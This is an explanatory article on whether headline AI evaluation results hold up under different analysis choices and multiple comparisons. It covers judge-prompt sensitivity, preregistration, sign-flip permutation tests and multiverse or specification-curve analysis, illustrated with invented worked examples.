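# Testing whether headline AI evaluation results survive other analysis choices and multiple comparisons

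## Headline evaluation results and the choices behind them

An AI evaluation is a set of questions or tasks that researchers give a model to measure a skill, such as solving mathematics problems, or a behaviour, such as complying with harmful requests. A published evaluation can contain hundreds of results, but it usually leads with one, called the headline result. This might be that a new model is 4 points more accurate than the old one, or that a change in training made a model safer across a wide range of tests.

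A headline result depends on the models, on luck in which test questions were chosen, and on decisions the evaluators could reasonably have made differently. Psychologists had the same problem in the early 2010s, when many published findings failed to replicate. In *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, Bell and Kampman (2021) urged machine-learning researchers to adopt the remedies psychologists had used.

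### From single items to one number

The smallest unit of an evaluation is an item, which is one question, request or task. The model answers it, and the evaluators score the answer. For a multiple-choice question, a few lines of code can compare the model's letter with the answer key. For an open-ended request, the evaluators usually instruct a second language model, called the judge, to return a verdict such as "harmful" or "not harmful".

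The evaluators then average the scores over an evaluation family, which is a group of related items that they take to measure one behaviour or skill. One example is MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. A score is hard to interpret on its own, so evaluators give the same items to two models, or to one model before and after some modification, and subtract one score from the other. When they have several families, they average the differences, most simply by giving every family equal weight.

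*Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) describes the process that produces a benchmark score as a five-stage pipeline: building the data set, writing the prompt, generating the answers, extracting and scoring them, and aggregating the scores. A change at any stage can change the final score even if the model stays the same.

### Standard errors, intervals and p-values

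*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the items in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool. Evaluators use the model's average score on the drawn items to estimate its average over the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical distance between the two. For items marked right or wrong, it is √(s(1−s)/n), where s is the observed score and n is the number of items. A model that answers 320 of 400 items correctly therefore scores 80%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points.

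A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, here from 76.1% to 83.9%. If evaluators repeatedly drew new items and built an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average.

If the baseline model answered 304 of the same 400 items correctly, or 76%, the gain is 4 points. An analyst who treats the two scores as unrelated gets a standard error of 2.9 points for the gain and an interval from −1.7 to 9.7. But both models faced the same items, and some items are hard for both. Miller recommends subtracting the scores item by item, which removes that shared difficulty. If the modified model got 40 items right that the baseline missed, and missed 24 that the baseline got right, the standard error of the gain falls to 2.0 points and the interval runs from 0.1 to 7.9, which just excludes zero.

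The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that the two models are equally good over the whole pool of items. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis were true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A one-sided test counts only results in the predicted direction as extreme, while a two-sided test counts equally large results in either direction. The gain of 4 points is two standard errors from zero, so its one-sided p-value is about 0.022 and its two-sided p-value about 0.045. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05, which for a two-sided test means that the 95% interval excludes zero. Because the calculation assumes that the models are equal, a p-value of 0.045 does not mean that there is a 4.5% chance that they are.

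*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for comparing models' evaluation results, gives an example of a fully stated headline result: a gain of 3.1 points on 1,319 items, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.0 and a p-value of 0.002. The p-value comes from a permutation test, which compares the observed gap with the gaps that arise after randomly swapping the two models' labels.

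### Two ways to go wrong

Even when every calculation is correct, an analyst can produce a misleading headline result by choosing one analysis out of many, or by running many tests and reporting the best.

An analytic choice is a decision about scoring, exclusion, weighting or modelling that the analyst could defensibly have made otherwise. A specification is one complete set of such choices, and it gives one estimate. If an analyst tries ten specifications and reports only the one with the largest gain, the standard error reported with it accounts for chance in which items were drawn but not for the search across specifications. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) examines embedding models, which turn text into vectors for search and classification. For most of them, the published score was above the median of the scores that the same model reached across a range of plausible prompts. A developer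 who keeps the prompt that worked best during development will produce this pattern, even when acting in good faith.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) tested language models for anchoring, the human tendency to let an arbitrary number pull an estimate towards it. The experiment crossed nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. Across the resulting 2,430 combinations, the measured effect ranged from negative to stronger than is typical in humans. This range overstates the effect of analysis choices alone, because models and questions may really differ and only the outlier rule is a choice about how to analyse data already collected. It still gives a fair picture of how much a researcher could vary the result by reporting a few combinations and omitting the rest.

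Running many tests raises the chance of a false positive, meaning a significant result where there is no effect, even if the evaluator fixes every detail of each test beforehand. Suppose an evaluator runs 20 independent probes, each testing a single behaviour, and the modification changes none of those behaviours. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of avoiding one in all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. That leaves about a 64% chance of at least one false positive, which the evaluator could then put in the headline.

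The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a collection of test tasks for AI research agents, includes a case in which a supervisor wants to publish the one significant experiment out of 12 and suppress the others. That experiment has p = 0.031, which is well above the corrected threshold of 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042.

The 64% figure assumes independent tests, but tests in AI evaluation are often related. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) starts from a finding by Singh and colleagues that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its Llama 4 model on a public comparison platform before one release. Variants of one model succeed and fail on largely the same items, so testing 27 of them gives fewer chances of a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models. In the scenarios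 Yang and Chen computed, 27 related variants needed the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones. The Bonferroni rule remains valid under any such dependence but can be stricter than necessary.

Some published gaps between models lack statistical support even before correction for multiple comparisons. Yang and Chen examined 394 claims that one model on the Open LLM Leaderboard outranks the one directly below it. Of these, 391 lacked statistical support when tested individually, counting only the uncertainty from sampling the test items.

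### The usual analytic choices

Vaccaro lists 31 points at which a researcher can steer an experiment on AI agents. Seven choices matter most often for a headline result:

- the wording of the prompt
- the judge model and its instructions
- the scoring rule
- the treatment of refusals and unparseable answers
- the evaluation families to include
- the weight of each family in the average
- the statistical model

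Changing the prompt means running the model again. Researchers can change most of the other analysis choices afterwards using stored answers, which makes those choices easy to check but also easy to exploit.

Researchers have studied judges more closely than the other choices. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' responses to the 400 harmful requests in the HarmBench benchmark and had one judge model classify them under 12 differently worded prompts, all with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, depending on the prompt. GPT-4.1's share varied by only 2.1 percentage points, and the average range across the six models was 13.4 points.

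Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels such shifts only in part. In Zhang's results, DeepSeek V3 comes out worse than GPT-4.1 under every prompt, but the gap is 10.1 points under one prompt and 32.3 under another. Models with closer scores can even change order. GLM-5 looks safer than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some prompts and less safe under others. Zhang had no human labels to compare with, so this experiment can't show which prompt is the most accurate.

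Other work on judges is more reassuring about their average accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models mark answers to difficult questions, with the correct answer supplied, and found them 96.5% accurate on average. The judges differed by up to 56.1 points in leniency, the share of a judge's errors that come from passing a wrong answer. Because errors were rare, this has a limited effect on scores. If two judges both err at the average rate, a leniency gap of that size changes measured accuracy by about 4 points, which still matters when the headline result is a gain of 3 or 4 points.

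In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 repeatedly judge the same answers from two models to 500 prompts. Rerunning the judge with no changes altered the winner-or-tie outcome on 21.2% of the prompts, but the overall score moved by only about one point because changes in the two directions nearly cancelled out. Judge noise may therefore matter a great deal to anyone who relies on single verdicts, even if it has little effect on an average. Asking for only the verdict, which removed the reasoning and several other instructions, lowered the score by 4.09 points.

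The choice of scoring rule usually has little effect on results, but occasionally the effect is very large. In their audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, Berriche and colleagues compared different ways of extracting a model's answer from its text. The choice affected eight of ten models, with a median difference of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. By contrast, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) reports that rescoring with a better extraction procedure hardly changed the ranking of models (a rank correlation of 0.99 with the original). A gap of 80 points generally indicates a software fault rather than a difference of opinion about scoring. In one of the cybersecurity benchmarks, generation stopped at the first line break, which for one model came before it had given any answer. Fixing this and related settings raised that model's score by 85.9 points.

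Evaluators must decide whether to include refusals and unparseable answers in the denominator. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark of Japanese medical licensing questions, counts both as wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) excludes them. A model that answers 70 of 100 items correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 10 would score 70% under the first rule and 78% under the second. The two rules give nearly the same score when almost every answer is usable, as in the chatbot comparison, where 99.9% were. Missing verdicts from a judge raise the same issue, and they need not be random. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance task, while another declined none on identical prompts.

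The choice of evaluation families determines what the average measures. Of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks that Berriche and colleagues audited, four consist almost wholly of knowledge questions and a fifth almost wholly of questions that call for analysis. A "cybersecurity score" from the four would measure something different from a score on the fifth. Less obviously, the weights affect how noisy the average is. Yang and Chen examined an equally weighted average of MMLU and GSM8K, a set of 1,319 mathematics problems. GSM8K accounted for under 9% of the items but about 91% of the average's sampling variance, because the smaller benchmark has the noisier score and equal weighting counts it as much as the other.

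The remaining choice is the statistical model, meaning the assumptions behind the standard error. In the example above, pairing the items changed the model and moved zero from inside the interval to outside it. The model also determines whether related items, such as several questions about one passage, count as separate evidence.

### An invented example

The example below uses a small set of invented data to trace how these choices lead to a conclusion. An evaluator compares a modified model with its baseline on eight evaluation families. A positive difference means the modified model did better.

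| Evaluation family | Difference in percentage points (standard error) |
|---|---|
| A | 9 (2.70) |
| B | 6 (2.10) |
| C | 5 (1.85) |
| D | 4 (1.70) |
| E | 3 (1.50) |
| F | 2 (1.60) |
| G | −1 (1.30) |
| H | −2 (1.90) |

The differences add up to 26, and the evaluator gives each family equal weight. The headline result is an average gain of 3.25 points.

### Three views on checking a headline

Some researchers think evaluators should commit to one analysis before seeing any results, stick with it whatever the results are, and label any other analyses they try as exploratory.

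Others would have her run every defensible specification and report all the estimates, which is called a multiverse analysis. Readers can then see how many specifications support the headline result and which choices it depends on.

A third group would include the choice of prompts and judges in the error bar by treating them, like test items, as sources of variation in the score. The evaluator estimates each source's variance component, which is the amount of variance it contributes, and reports one estimate with an interval that accounts for all the sources.

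## The case for one analysis fixed in advance, tested by permutation

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the analyst would have run the same analysis whatever the data had shown, and fixing the analysis in advance makes that assumption true. If other data would have led her to drop an evaluation family or switch to another scoring rule, the assumption is false, and the p-value she reports will usually be too small.

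### The garden of forking paths

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, simulated experiments with no true effect to measure how much a few common research choices raise the rate of false positives. The simulated researcher could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the result, adjust for gender, or drop one of three experimental conditions. Each choice alone raised the rate from 5% to between 8% and 13%, and all four together raised it to 61%. An AI evaluator can similarly pick between two judges, generate answers to more items when p comes out at 0.08, adjust for answer length, or leave out one of the models.

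Most researchers don't work through such a list looking for a significant result, and many would truthfully say that they ran a single test. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, argue that this doesn't rule out a multiple comparisons problem. Their example is a researcher who expects Democrats and Republicans to perform differently on a mathematics problem depending on whether it concerns health care or the military. The difference might appear only among men, or only in one party, and either result would seem to fit the theory. The researcher looks at the data and tests the difference where it appears. She has run one test, but she would have run a different one if the data had been different, and the p-value doesn't account for that.

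The same thing can easily happen with the eight invented families. Suppose the result for family H is −2. The evaluator is surprised, reads the transcripts, finds that many items are ambiguous, and leaves H out. Her reason may be sound, but if the result had been +6, she would not have read the transcripts, and the ambiguous items would have stayed in. Across many evaluations, this kind of scrutiny removes disappointing families more often than pleasing ones, even if nobody intends it.

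Bell and Kampman describe a related habit, which psychologists call HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". In machine learning, it can mean trying several ideas on a benchmark and presenting the one that worked best as the original hypothesis. Researchers can do the same with their choice of metric or data set.

### What a plan has to fix

The remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses, experiments and analysis plan before they run anything. For an AI evaluation, the plan obviously has to cover the usual analytic choices, from the prompt to the weight of each family. Several other things are easier to forget:

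- the exact model versions and sampling settings
- the number of items, and the number of answers the model gives to each
- what happens to runs that crash or time out
- the statistic that will become the headline
- the test, its direction and the significance threshold

Evaluators also need a rule about reruns. An evaluator can often generate a complete new set of answers overnight, while a psychologist who dislikes her results has to recruit new participants. A plan that fixes the analysis but not which run counts still lets the evaluator pick the run she prefers. On public benchmarks, she has probably also seen how earlier versions of the model scored. Those scores may influence her choice of analysis, but she can list them in the plan.

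*Beyond Recall* (Gulaya, 2026) is an example of a study with a locked plan. Gulaya tests whether a language model predicts a person's reactions better when it receives facts about that person together with a document describing how the person reasons. The subjects are 14 people who wrote public-domain autobiographies, and judge models rate each prediction from 1 to 5. The plan names five judges, the rule for averaging their ratings and a single primary test, which is a two-sided comparison of the 14 subjects' scores with and without the extra material, at the 0.05 level. Gulaya treats all other analyses as descriptive.

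The drawback of sticking to such a plan is that flaws found later stay in the analysis. A later audit found that the lowest point on the rating scale covered both honest refusals and badly wrong predictions, and that judges sometimes gave refusals a 2 or a 3. Gulaya kept the planned analysis and reported the flaw alongside it, arguing that the flaw makes the average gain of 0.89 points too small. Readers may disagree with that argument, but they know that the flaw did not lead the researcher to switch to a more flattering analysis.

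It is less clear that preregistration suits exploratory work. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that researchers can hardly predict the outcome of a search over training settings, and that even psychologists dispute whether preregistration fits computational research. They suggest that researchers could state their search method in the plan, or explore freely first and keep that work clearly separate from the confirmatory test. The second option is usually practical for evaluations, because an evaluator can develop prompts and scoring rules on one set of items, freeze them, and run the planned test on unused items.

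### The sign-flip test

A fixed plan works with any valid test, but it suits a permutation test particularly well because the evaluator can check every step by counting. For paired differences, such as one difference per evaluation family, the appropriate version is the sign-flip test, which has four steps.

1. Choose a statistic. Here it is the sum of the differences, which orders the possible results in the same way as their equally weighted average.
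2. State the null hypothesis. Each difference comes from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, so that +9 would have been exactly as likely as −9, and the families are independent of one another.
3. Keep the sizes of the differences and list every way of attaching plus and minus signs to them. With G families there are 2^G patterns, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. Compute the sum for each.
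4. Count the patterns whose sum is at least as extreme as the observed one, including the observed pattern itself, and divide by 2^G.

The symmetry in step 2 holds because, if the modification does nothing, it is arbitrary which of the two models is labeled "modified". Swapping the labels in one family reverses the sign of that family's difference and changes nothing else.

The invented data have eight families, so there are 2⁸ = 256 patterns of plus and minus signs. The sizes of the differences are 9, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 2, which add up to 32. Giving a difference a minus sign lowers the sum by twice its size, so a pattern reaches the observed sum of 26 only if the sizes of its negative differences add up to 3 or less, which is true of seven patterns.

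| Families with a minus sign | Sum |
|---|---|
| none | 32 |
| G | 30 |
| F | 28 |
| H | 28 |
| E | 26 |
| F and G | 26 |
| G and H (the observed pattern) | 26 |

The one-sided p-value is therefore 7/256, or 0.027. Reversing all the signs in each of these seven patterns gives seven more, with sums of −26 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 14/256, or 0.055. Ties matter in a count this small. Counting only sums above 26 would leave out the observed pattern and the two that tie with it, and would give a two-sided p-value of 8/256, or 0.031.

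### Why the plan must name the test and its direction

At the usual threshold of 0.05, the evaluator's result is significant if she planned a one-sided test but not if she planned a two-sided test. Either plan is defensible. A developer who wants to know only whether a change improved safety might choose the one-sided test, although she can't then claim to have detected harm. But the evaluator can't wait to see which way the differences point and then test in that direction, because that doubles her chance of a false positive to about 10%.

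The result also depends on the choice of test. A t-test divides the average difference by a standard error that the analyst estimates from the spread of the eight numbers, and it assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the sizes of the differences with their ranks, from smallest to largest, and then flips signs in the same way as before. On the invented data the three tests give these results:

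| Test | Two-sided p | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-flip test on the sum | 0.055 | 0.027 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank test | 0.047 | 0.023 |
| t-test | 0.039 | 0.019 |

These p-values provide nearly the same strength of evidence, but two of the three two-sided tests count as significant and the third does not. An evaluator who is free to choose a test after seeing the results therefore has a good chance of finding a significant one. She could also get a significant result by dropping family H after seeing its sign. The remaining seven families have a sum of 28, and only 4 of their 128 sign patterns are as extreme, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.031.

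The sign-flip test leaves her some freedom after the data arrive, because it takes the sizes of the differences as given and treats only their signs as random. The test stays valid after any decision she would have made in the same way with all the signs hidden. For instance, a colleague could hide from her which model is which, and she could then use each family's overall refusal rate or noisiness to decide what to exclude. Hiding the labels also exposes weak reasons for excluding a family. If she wanted to drop H because its standard error is 1.90, the same rule would remove A and B, whose standard errors are higher.

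### The smallest possible p-value

The most favourable result is one in which every difference has the same sign. Only that pattern and its mirror image are then as extreme as the data, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value for G families is 2/2^G. For eight families it is 2/256, or about 0.008. For five families it is 2/32, or 0.0625, so a two-sided sign-flip test cannot reach 0.05, however large the gains are or however many items each family contains. An evaluator with five families needs either a sixth family or a one-sided test, each of which lowers the minimum to 0.031.

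Correcting for multiple tests raises the number of families needed. With 12 tests, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0042, and the evaluator would need at least nine families in each test to have any chance of meeting it. She can work this out before spending anything on computation.

### Random flips for larger problems

Twenty families have about a million sign patterns, and 30 prompts have over a billion. With that many patterns, analysts draw a random sample instead of listing them all. If they draw B patterns and b of them are at least as extreme as the observed result, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1). For example, if 12 of 9,999 patterns are at least that extreme, the p-value is 13/10,000, or 0.0013.

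The added one stands for the observed pattern. Under the null hypothesis, that pattern is one more random draw from the same set, so the analyst has B + 1 equally likely patterns to compare. The chance that the observed pattern ranks among the k most extreme is at most k/(B + 1), which is what a p-value of k/(B + 1) should mean. Phipson and Smyth (2010) state the practical conclusion in their title, *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Without the added one, an analyst whose random patterns are all less extreme than the observed one would report p = 0, as if the result were impossible under the null hypothesis. The error is worst when she runs many tests, because a p-value of zero stays significant after any correction for multiple comparisons.

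### Permutation tests in two evaluations

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether language models give more uniform answers than people do. They had 23 models answer 30 open-ended prompts in each of 13 languages, 50 times per prompt, and collected about three answers to each prompt from different people. For each prompt, they subtracted the similarity among the human answers from the similarity among a model's answers, then tested the average difference with 20,000 random sign flips. Average similarity was 0.857 for the models and 0.657 for the people.

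The 23 models and 13 languages make 299 combinations, so the researchers also applied Holm's procedure, a correction for multiple tests that starts from the Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/299, or about 0.00017. With 5,000 random flips, the smallest possible p-value would have been 0.0002, so no combination could have passed. They used 20,000 flips, which lowered the minimum to 0.00005, and found 271 combinations significantly more uniform than the human answers.

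Davey and colleagues also ran the Wilcoxon test. With their main measure of similarity, which compares numerical representations of the texts' meaning, it found 270 significant combinations, almost the same number as the sign-flip test. With a cruder measure, the overlap in four-character sequences, the sign-flip test found 232 and the Wilcoxon test 254. An analyst free to choose between the tests after seeing those results could have gained 22 significant combinations. The study's main conclusion does not depend on that choice, because each of the 23 models gave significantly more uniform answers than the humans did under both tests and both measures.

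The disagreement may arise because the null hypothesis fits these data imperfectly. Each model's figure is based on 50 answers and each human figure on about three. The researchers correctly point out that this imbalance affects the variance of a prompt's difference and not its expected value. However, the sign-flip test also requires the difference to be distributed symmetrically around zero, and the difference between a precise figure and a very noisy one can be skewed. This skew hardly matters with 390 prompts and a gap of 0.200, but it could matter for a single model in a single language, with 30 prompts and a small gap.

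The second evaluation, *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026), ranks 13 language models by the speed, energy use and peak memory of the code they write in seven programming languages. It compares solutions only within a cell, meaning one problem in one programming language. It treats each pair of correct solutions in a cell as a duel and fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each language model a strength. A language model's chance of winning a duel is its own strength divided by the sum of both models' strengths.

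Their "LLM shuffle test" checks whether the models differ at all. If they didn't, the solutions within a cell would be interchangeable, so the researchers shuffle the model labels on the solutions within each cell, refit the strengths, and repeat this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the strengths spread out at least as much as in the real data. With only two models, shuffling a cell would either swap the two labels or leave them alone, which is a sign flip.

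On a set of 99 problems from the programming site LeetCode, the test found clear differences in speed and energy use (p < 0.001) but not in peak memory (p = 0.092). On a second set of ten heavier programs, it found differences in all three, with p = 0.019 for memory. Rua and colleagues describe the p-value as a plain share, without the added one, but including it would only change 0.019 to 0.020. The assumption that the cells are independent is a more serious concern. A model that chooses a slow algorithm in Python may well choose it in Java too. Shuffling each cell separately breaks that link, which can make the shuffled strengths look more alike than they should. The memory result on the ten programs is most at risk from this problem.

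Their second permutation test examined whether the ranking of models changes with the programming language. They measured agreement between rankings on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. On the LeetCode problems, the average agreement between two languages was 0.50. Each ranking is noisy, so agreement would fall somewhat below 1 even if the language made no difference. Shuffling the languages within each problem shows how far it would fall, and the average agreement after shuffling was 0.72. The real figure is well below that (p < 0.001), so the language does matter. On the ten heavier programs, agreement was 0.55 and the shuffled figure was 0.54, which gives no evidence that language matters for those programs.

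### When the shuffle has the wrong null hypothesis

A permutation test can give a precise answer to the wrong question. The risk is greatest when the two quantities being tested share a component, as in a regression of gains on baseline scores. Besides the average gain, Gulaya's study examines whether the extra material helps most with people the model knew little about beforehand. It measures prior knowledge by the baseline, which is the model's score when it receives no information about the person. The gain is the score with facts and document minus the baseline, so the baseline is part of both quantities.

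The baseline is thus on both sides of the comparison, once with a minus sign. Write X for the baseline and Y for the final score. The slope of the gain on the baseline is

cov(Y − X, X) / var(X) = cov(Y, X) / var(X) − 1,

which is the slope of the final score on the baseline, minus one. If the two scores have nothing to do with each other, the slope of the gain is −1. A slope of −0.96 for the gain, for example, is the same fact as a slope of +0.04 for the final score. It would be wrong to read it as strong evidence of a relationship, because it is almost exactly what two unrelated scores would give.

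Shuffling the gains among the subjects does not reveal the problem. For example, four invented people have baselines of 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.4 and final scores of 2.7, 2.9, 2.9 and 2.7. The final scores have no linear relationship with the baselines, but the gains are 1.5, 1.3, 0.9 and 0.3, and their slope against baseline is exactly −1. Of the 24 ways to assign these gains to the four people, the observed one has the steepest downward slope, so the one-sided p-value is 1/24, or 0.042. Shuffling the gains breaks the arithmetical link between each gain and its own baseline, so the test compares the slope with zero. If the analyst instead shuffles the final scores and then subtracts each person's own baseline, the slopes centre on −1, which is the observed slope.

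A slope near −1 can still be real, since the extra material might bring the model to about the same level for everybody, and people with low baselines would then gain more. But it can also come from noise, because a baseline that is too low by chance makes the gain look too large. If the baselines differ only by chance and the extra material does nothing, the expected slope is −1. If everyone truly gains the same amount and a fifth of the variance between baselines is noise, the expected slope is −0.2. Gulaya's baselines are averaged over 39 questions and five judges, so noise is unlikely to explain a slope close to −1 by itself.

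An analyst can separate the two explanations by splitting the questions, using the baseline score on one half to measure prior knowledge and computing the gain on the other half. Bad luck on the first half's baseline then has no effect on the gain in the second half. If everyone truly gains the same amount, the expected slope is now zero, and shuffling the gains is a fair test.

Gulaya lists a permutation test among the checks added to the study after peer review, and one appendix offers a "coupling-free reframing" of the relationship, so the overlap was noticed. The overlap does not affect the planned primary test, which measures the average gain and does not use the baseline as a predictor.

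The sign-flip test on evaluation families can also have the wrong null hypothesis. A modification that lowers the score by 1 point in seven families and raises it by 7 points in the eighth has an average effect of zero, but its effects are not symmetric around zero. The test is exact for the hypothesis that the modification does nothing, but it is not guaranteed to be exact for the weaker hypothesis that gains and losses cancel out. The evaluator therefore has to state in the plan which hypothesis the test is meant to reject.

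### Only one of many defensible analyses

The main objection to this approach is that fixing one analysis in advance doesn't show that other analyses would give the same result. Bell and Kampman raise this objection even though they recommend preregistration. They describe the possible choices as a tree with one set of results at each leaf, and note that a preregistered conclusion still comes from a single leaf. They don't consider a result robust if it holds at only a few leaves.

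Defenders of a fixed plan can still argue that it controls the false positive rate. If the modification does nothing and the test's assumptions hold, a planned test at the 0.05 level produces a false positive at most 5% of the time. For the two-sided sign-flip test on eight families, the limit is 12/256, or 4.7%, because its p-value can take only certain values. This holds even for a poor analysis, provided that it was chosen without using the data. The guarantee is lost if an evaluator looks at ten analyses and picks the best, or looks at only one but chooses it based on the data.

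The reply is a good one, but the guarantee protects only against chance in the data, not against a bad choice in the plan. In Zhang's experiment, the wording of the judge prompt decided whether GLM-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked safer. Two teams could each preregister a different wording, run their tests without statistical error and publish opposite conclusions. More items would only make both teams more confident, and neither could discover the disagreement from its own planned analysis.

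## The case for reporting every defensible analysis

If a team scores its responses under two judge prompts and publishes both results, readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the prompt. Multiverse analysis applies the same idea to every analytic choice.

If two analyses are equally defensible, a researcher has no grounds for preferring one result over the other. A researcher who reports only one presents an arbitrary choice as if the data had settled it. The standard error doesn't reflect this choice, because it would be no larger if the other analysis gave a completely different estimate.

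Steegen and colleagues made this case in 2016 by reanalysing data on how fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes. *What a multiverse good for anyway?* (Hullman, 2026) describes their analysis as a kind of postmortem, which showed that the results could have been different. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, adds evidence from projects in which many teams independently analysed the same data. The teams got different results because they made different reasonable choices, not because they made errors.

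Short and colleagues also claim that a preregistered analysis can still have an inflated false positive rate, because the researcher could have planned a different one. This is hard to accept, because fixing the plan in advance limits the false positive rate no matter how many other plans the researcher might have written. Their other criticism, which Bell and Kampman share, is much stronger. One planned analysis doesn't show whether the other plans would have given a similar result.

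### From a list of specifications to a curve

A specification curve is a multiverse analysis with a particular kind of plot and a test of all the results together. It has three steps.

The first step is to list the specifications. In an example from Short and colleagues, a researcher has three ways to measure a variable, two ways to process the data, three statistical models and two ways to fit them, which makes 3 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 36 specifications. An AI evaluator would also have 36 with three judge prompts, two rules for refusals, three ways to weight the evaluation families and two ways to compute the standard error.

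Not every combination belongs on the list. A strict rule for removing outliers and a complicated statistical model may each be reasonable, but a small data set may not support both at once. The researcher therefore has to check complete specifications, not just individual options, and remove any that duplicate others. Researchers often disagree about which alternatives are fair, and the later steps can't settle that disagreement.

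The second step is to plot the estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one. If the curve is nearly flat, the choices made little difference. If the lowest estimates all come from the same judge prompt, the reader can see this in the grid and ask what is unusual about that prompt.

The third step is to test the specifications jointly. Three specifications of the invented data illustrate this. The evaluator could include all eight families, leave out family A because one very large gain shouldn't determine the headline result, or leave out family H because many of its items are ambiguous. The sign-flip test gives a p-value for each specification.

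| Specification | Average gain in points | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 2.43 | 14/128 = 0.109 |
| All eight families | 3.25 | 14/256 = 0.055 |
| Without H | 4.00 | 4/128 = 0.031 |

All three estimates are positive, and one is significant. The joint test measures how unusual this set of results would be if the modification did nothing.

### The joint test

The analyst relabels the data in a way that the null hypothesis allows, reruns every specification on the relabelled data, and reduces the resulting curve to a single number. She repeats this many times and counts how often the number is at least as extreme as the one from the real data. She can use any of three numbers:

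- the median estimate
- the share of estimates that have the more common sign
- the share of specifications that are significant

Each relabelling must apply to all the specifications at once. In the invented example, the evaluator takes each of the 256 patterns of plus and minus signs and computes the average with all eight families, the average without A and the average without H, and the p-value for each. This gives 256 small curves to compare with the real one.

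| Summary of the curve | Observed | Patterns at least as extreme | Joint p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median estimate, in either direction | 3.25 | 14 of 256 | 0.055 |
| Estimates with the more common sign | 3 of 3 | 162 of 256 | 0.63 |
| Significant specifications | 1 of 3 | 16 of 256 | 0.063 |

The second row may be surprising. All three estimates are positive, but they would have the same sign 63% of the time even if the modification did nothing. If the estimates were independent, this would happen 25% of the time. They agree more often because any two of these specifications share at least six of the eight families, so whatever raises one average usually raises the others.

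The three summaries can also disagree. An analyst who computes all three and reports the smallest joint p-value has the same problem that the joint test was meant to solve, so she should choose one summary in advance.

### Why "90% of specifications are significant" is not a probability

In a multiverse analysis, 90% of specifications can be significant even when there is no effect, so that share is not the probability that the effect is real. As an extreme example, if an analyst runs 100 specifications that differ only in how they round the scores, they are effectively one test. With no effect, nearly all 100 will be significant about 5% of the time, and nearly none will be significant otherwise. A share of 90% or more is then about as likely as a false positive from a single test.

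The share also depends on how finely the analyst divides her choices. Suppose the evaluator replaces "without H" with three versions that remove H's ambiguous items in slightly different ways, and all three are significant. The share of significant specifications rises from one in three to three in five, although she has learned almost nothing new. Hullman warns against treating the relative frequency of an outcome as a guide to how likely it is to be correct. That reading would require every specification to be equally plausible, and the specifications listed are rarely a random sample.

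The share is still a useful summary in the joint test, where the analyst compares it with the shares that the same list of specifications produces when there is no effect, so near-duplicates affect both sides of the comparison.

### Testing the smallest p-value

A developer who has run three specifications will probably want to report the most favourable one, here the one without H (p = 0.031). She can do so honestly if she adjusts the p-value for having chosen among three. The Bonferroni correction multiplies it by three, which gives 0.094.

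The shared sign patterns give a less strict adjustment. For each of the 256 patterns, the evaluator finds the smallest of the three p-values and checks whether it is 0.031 or lower. Seven patterns with mostly plus signs pass:

| Families with a minus sign | p, all eight | p, without A | p, without H |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| G | 0.016 | 0.031 | 0.031 |
| F | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.047 |
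| H | 0.031 | 0.063 | 0.016 |
| G and H (the observed pattern) | 0.055 | 0.109 | 0.031 |
| A | 0.359 | 0.016 | 0.438 |
| A and G | 0.438 | 0.031 | 0.531 |

Reversing all the signs gives seven more, so 14 of the 256 patterns contain at least one p-value this small. The adjusted p-value is 14/256, or 0.055. (It is a coincidence that the unadjusted test on all eight families gives the same number.)

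The table also shows why the Bonferroni correction is stricter. Each specification reaches 0.031 in 8 of the 256 patterns. If the three specifications never shared a pattern, there would be 24 such patterns, and 24/256 is the Bonferroni value of 0.094. But the specifications share most of their data, so they often reach 0.031 in the same pattern. For example, the pattern with no minus signs counts three times in the Bonferroni calculation and only once in the permutation version. The more the specifications overlap, the more the evaluator gains from the permutation version. With hundreds of nearly identical specifications, the Bonferroni correction would make it almost impossible to detect any effect.

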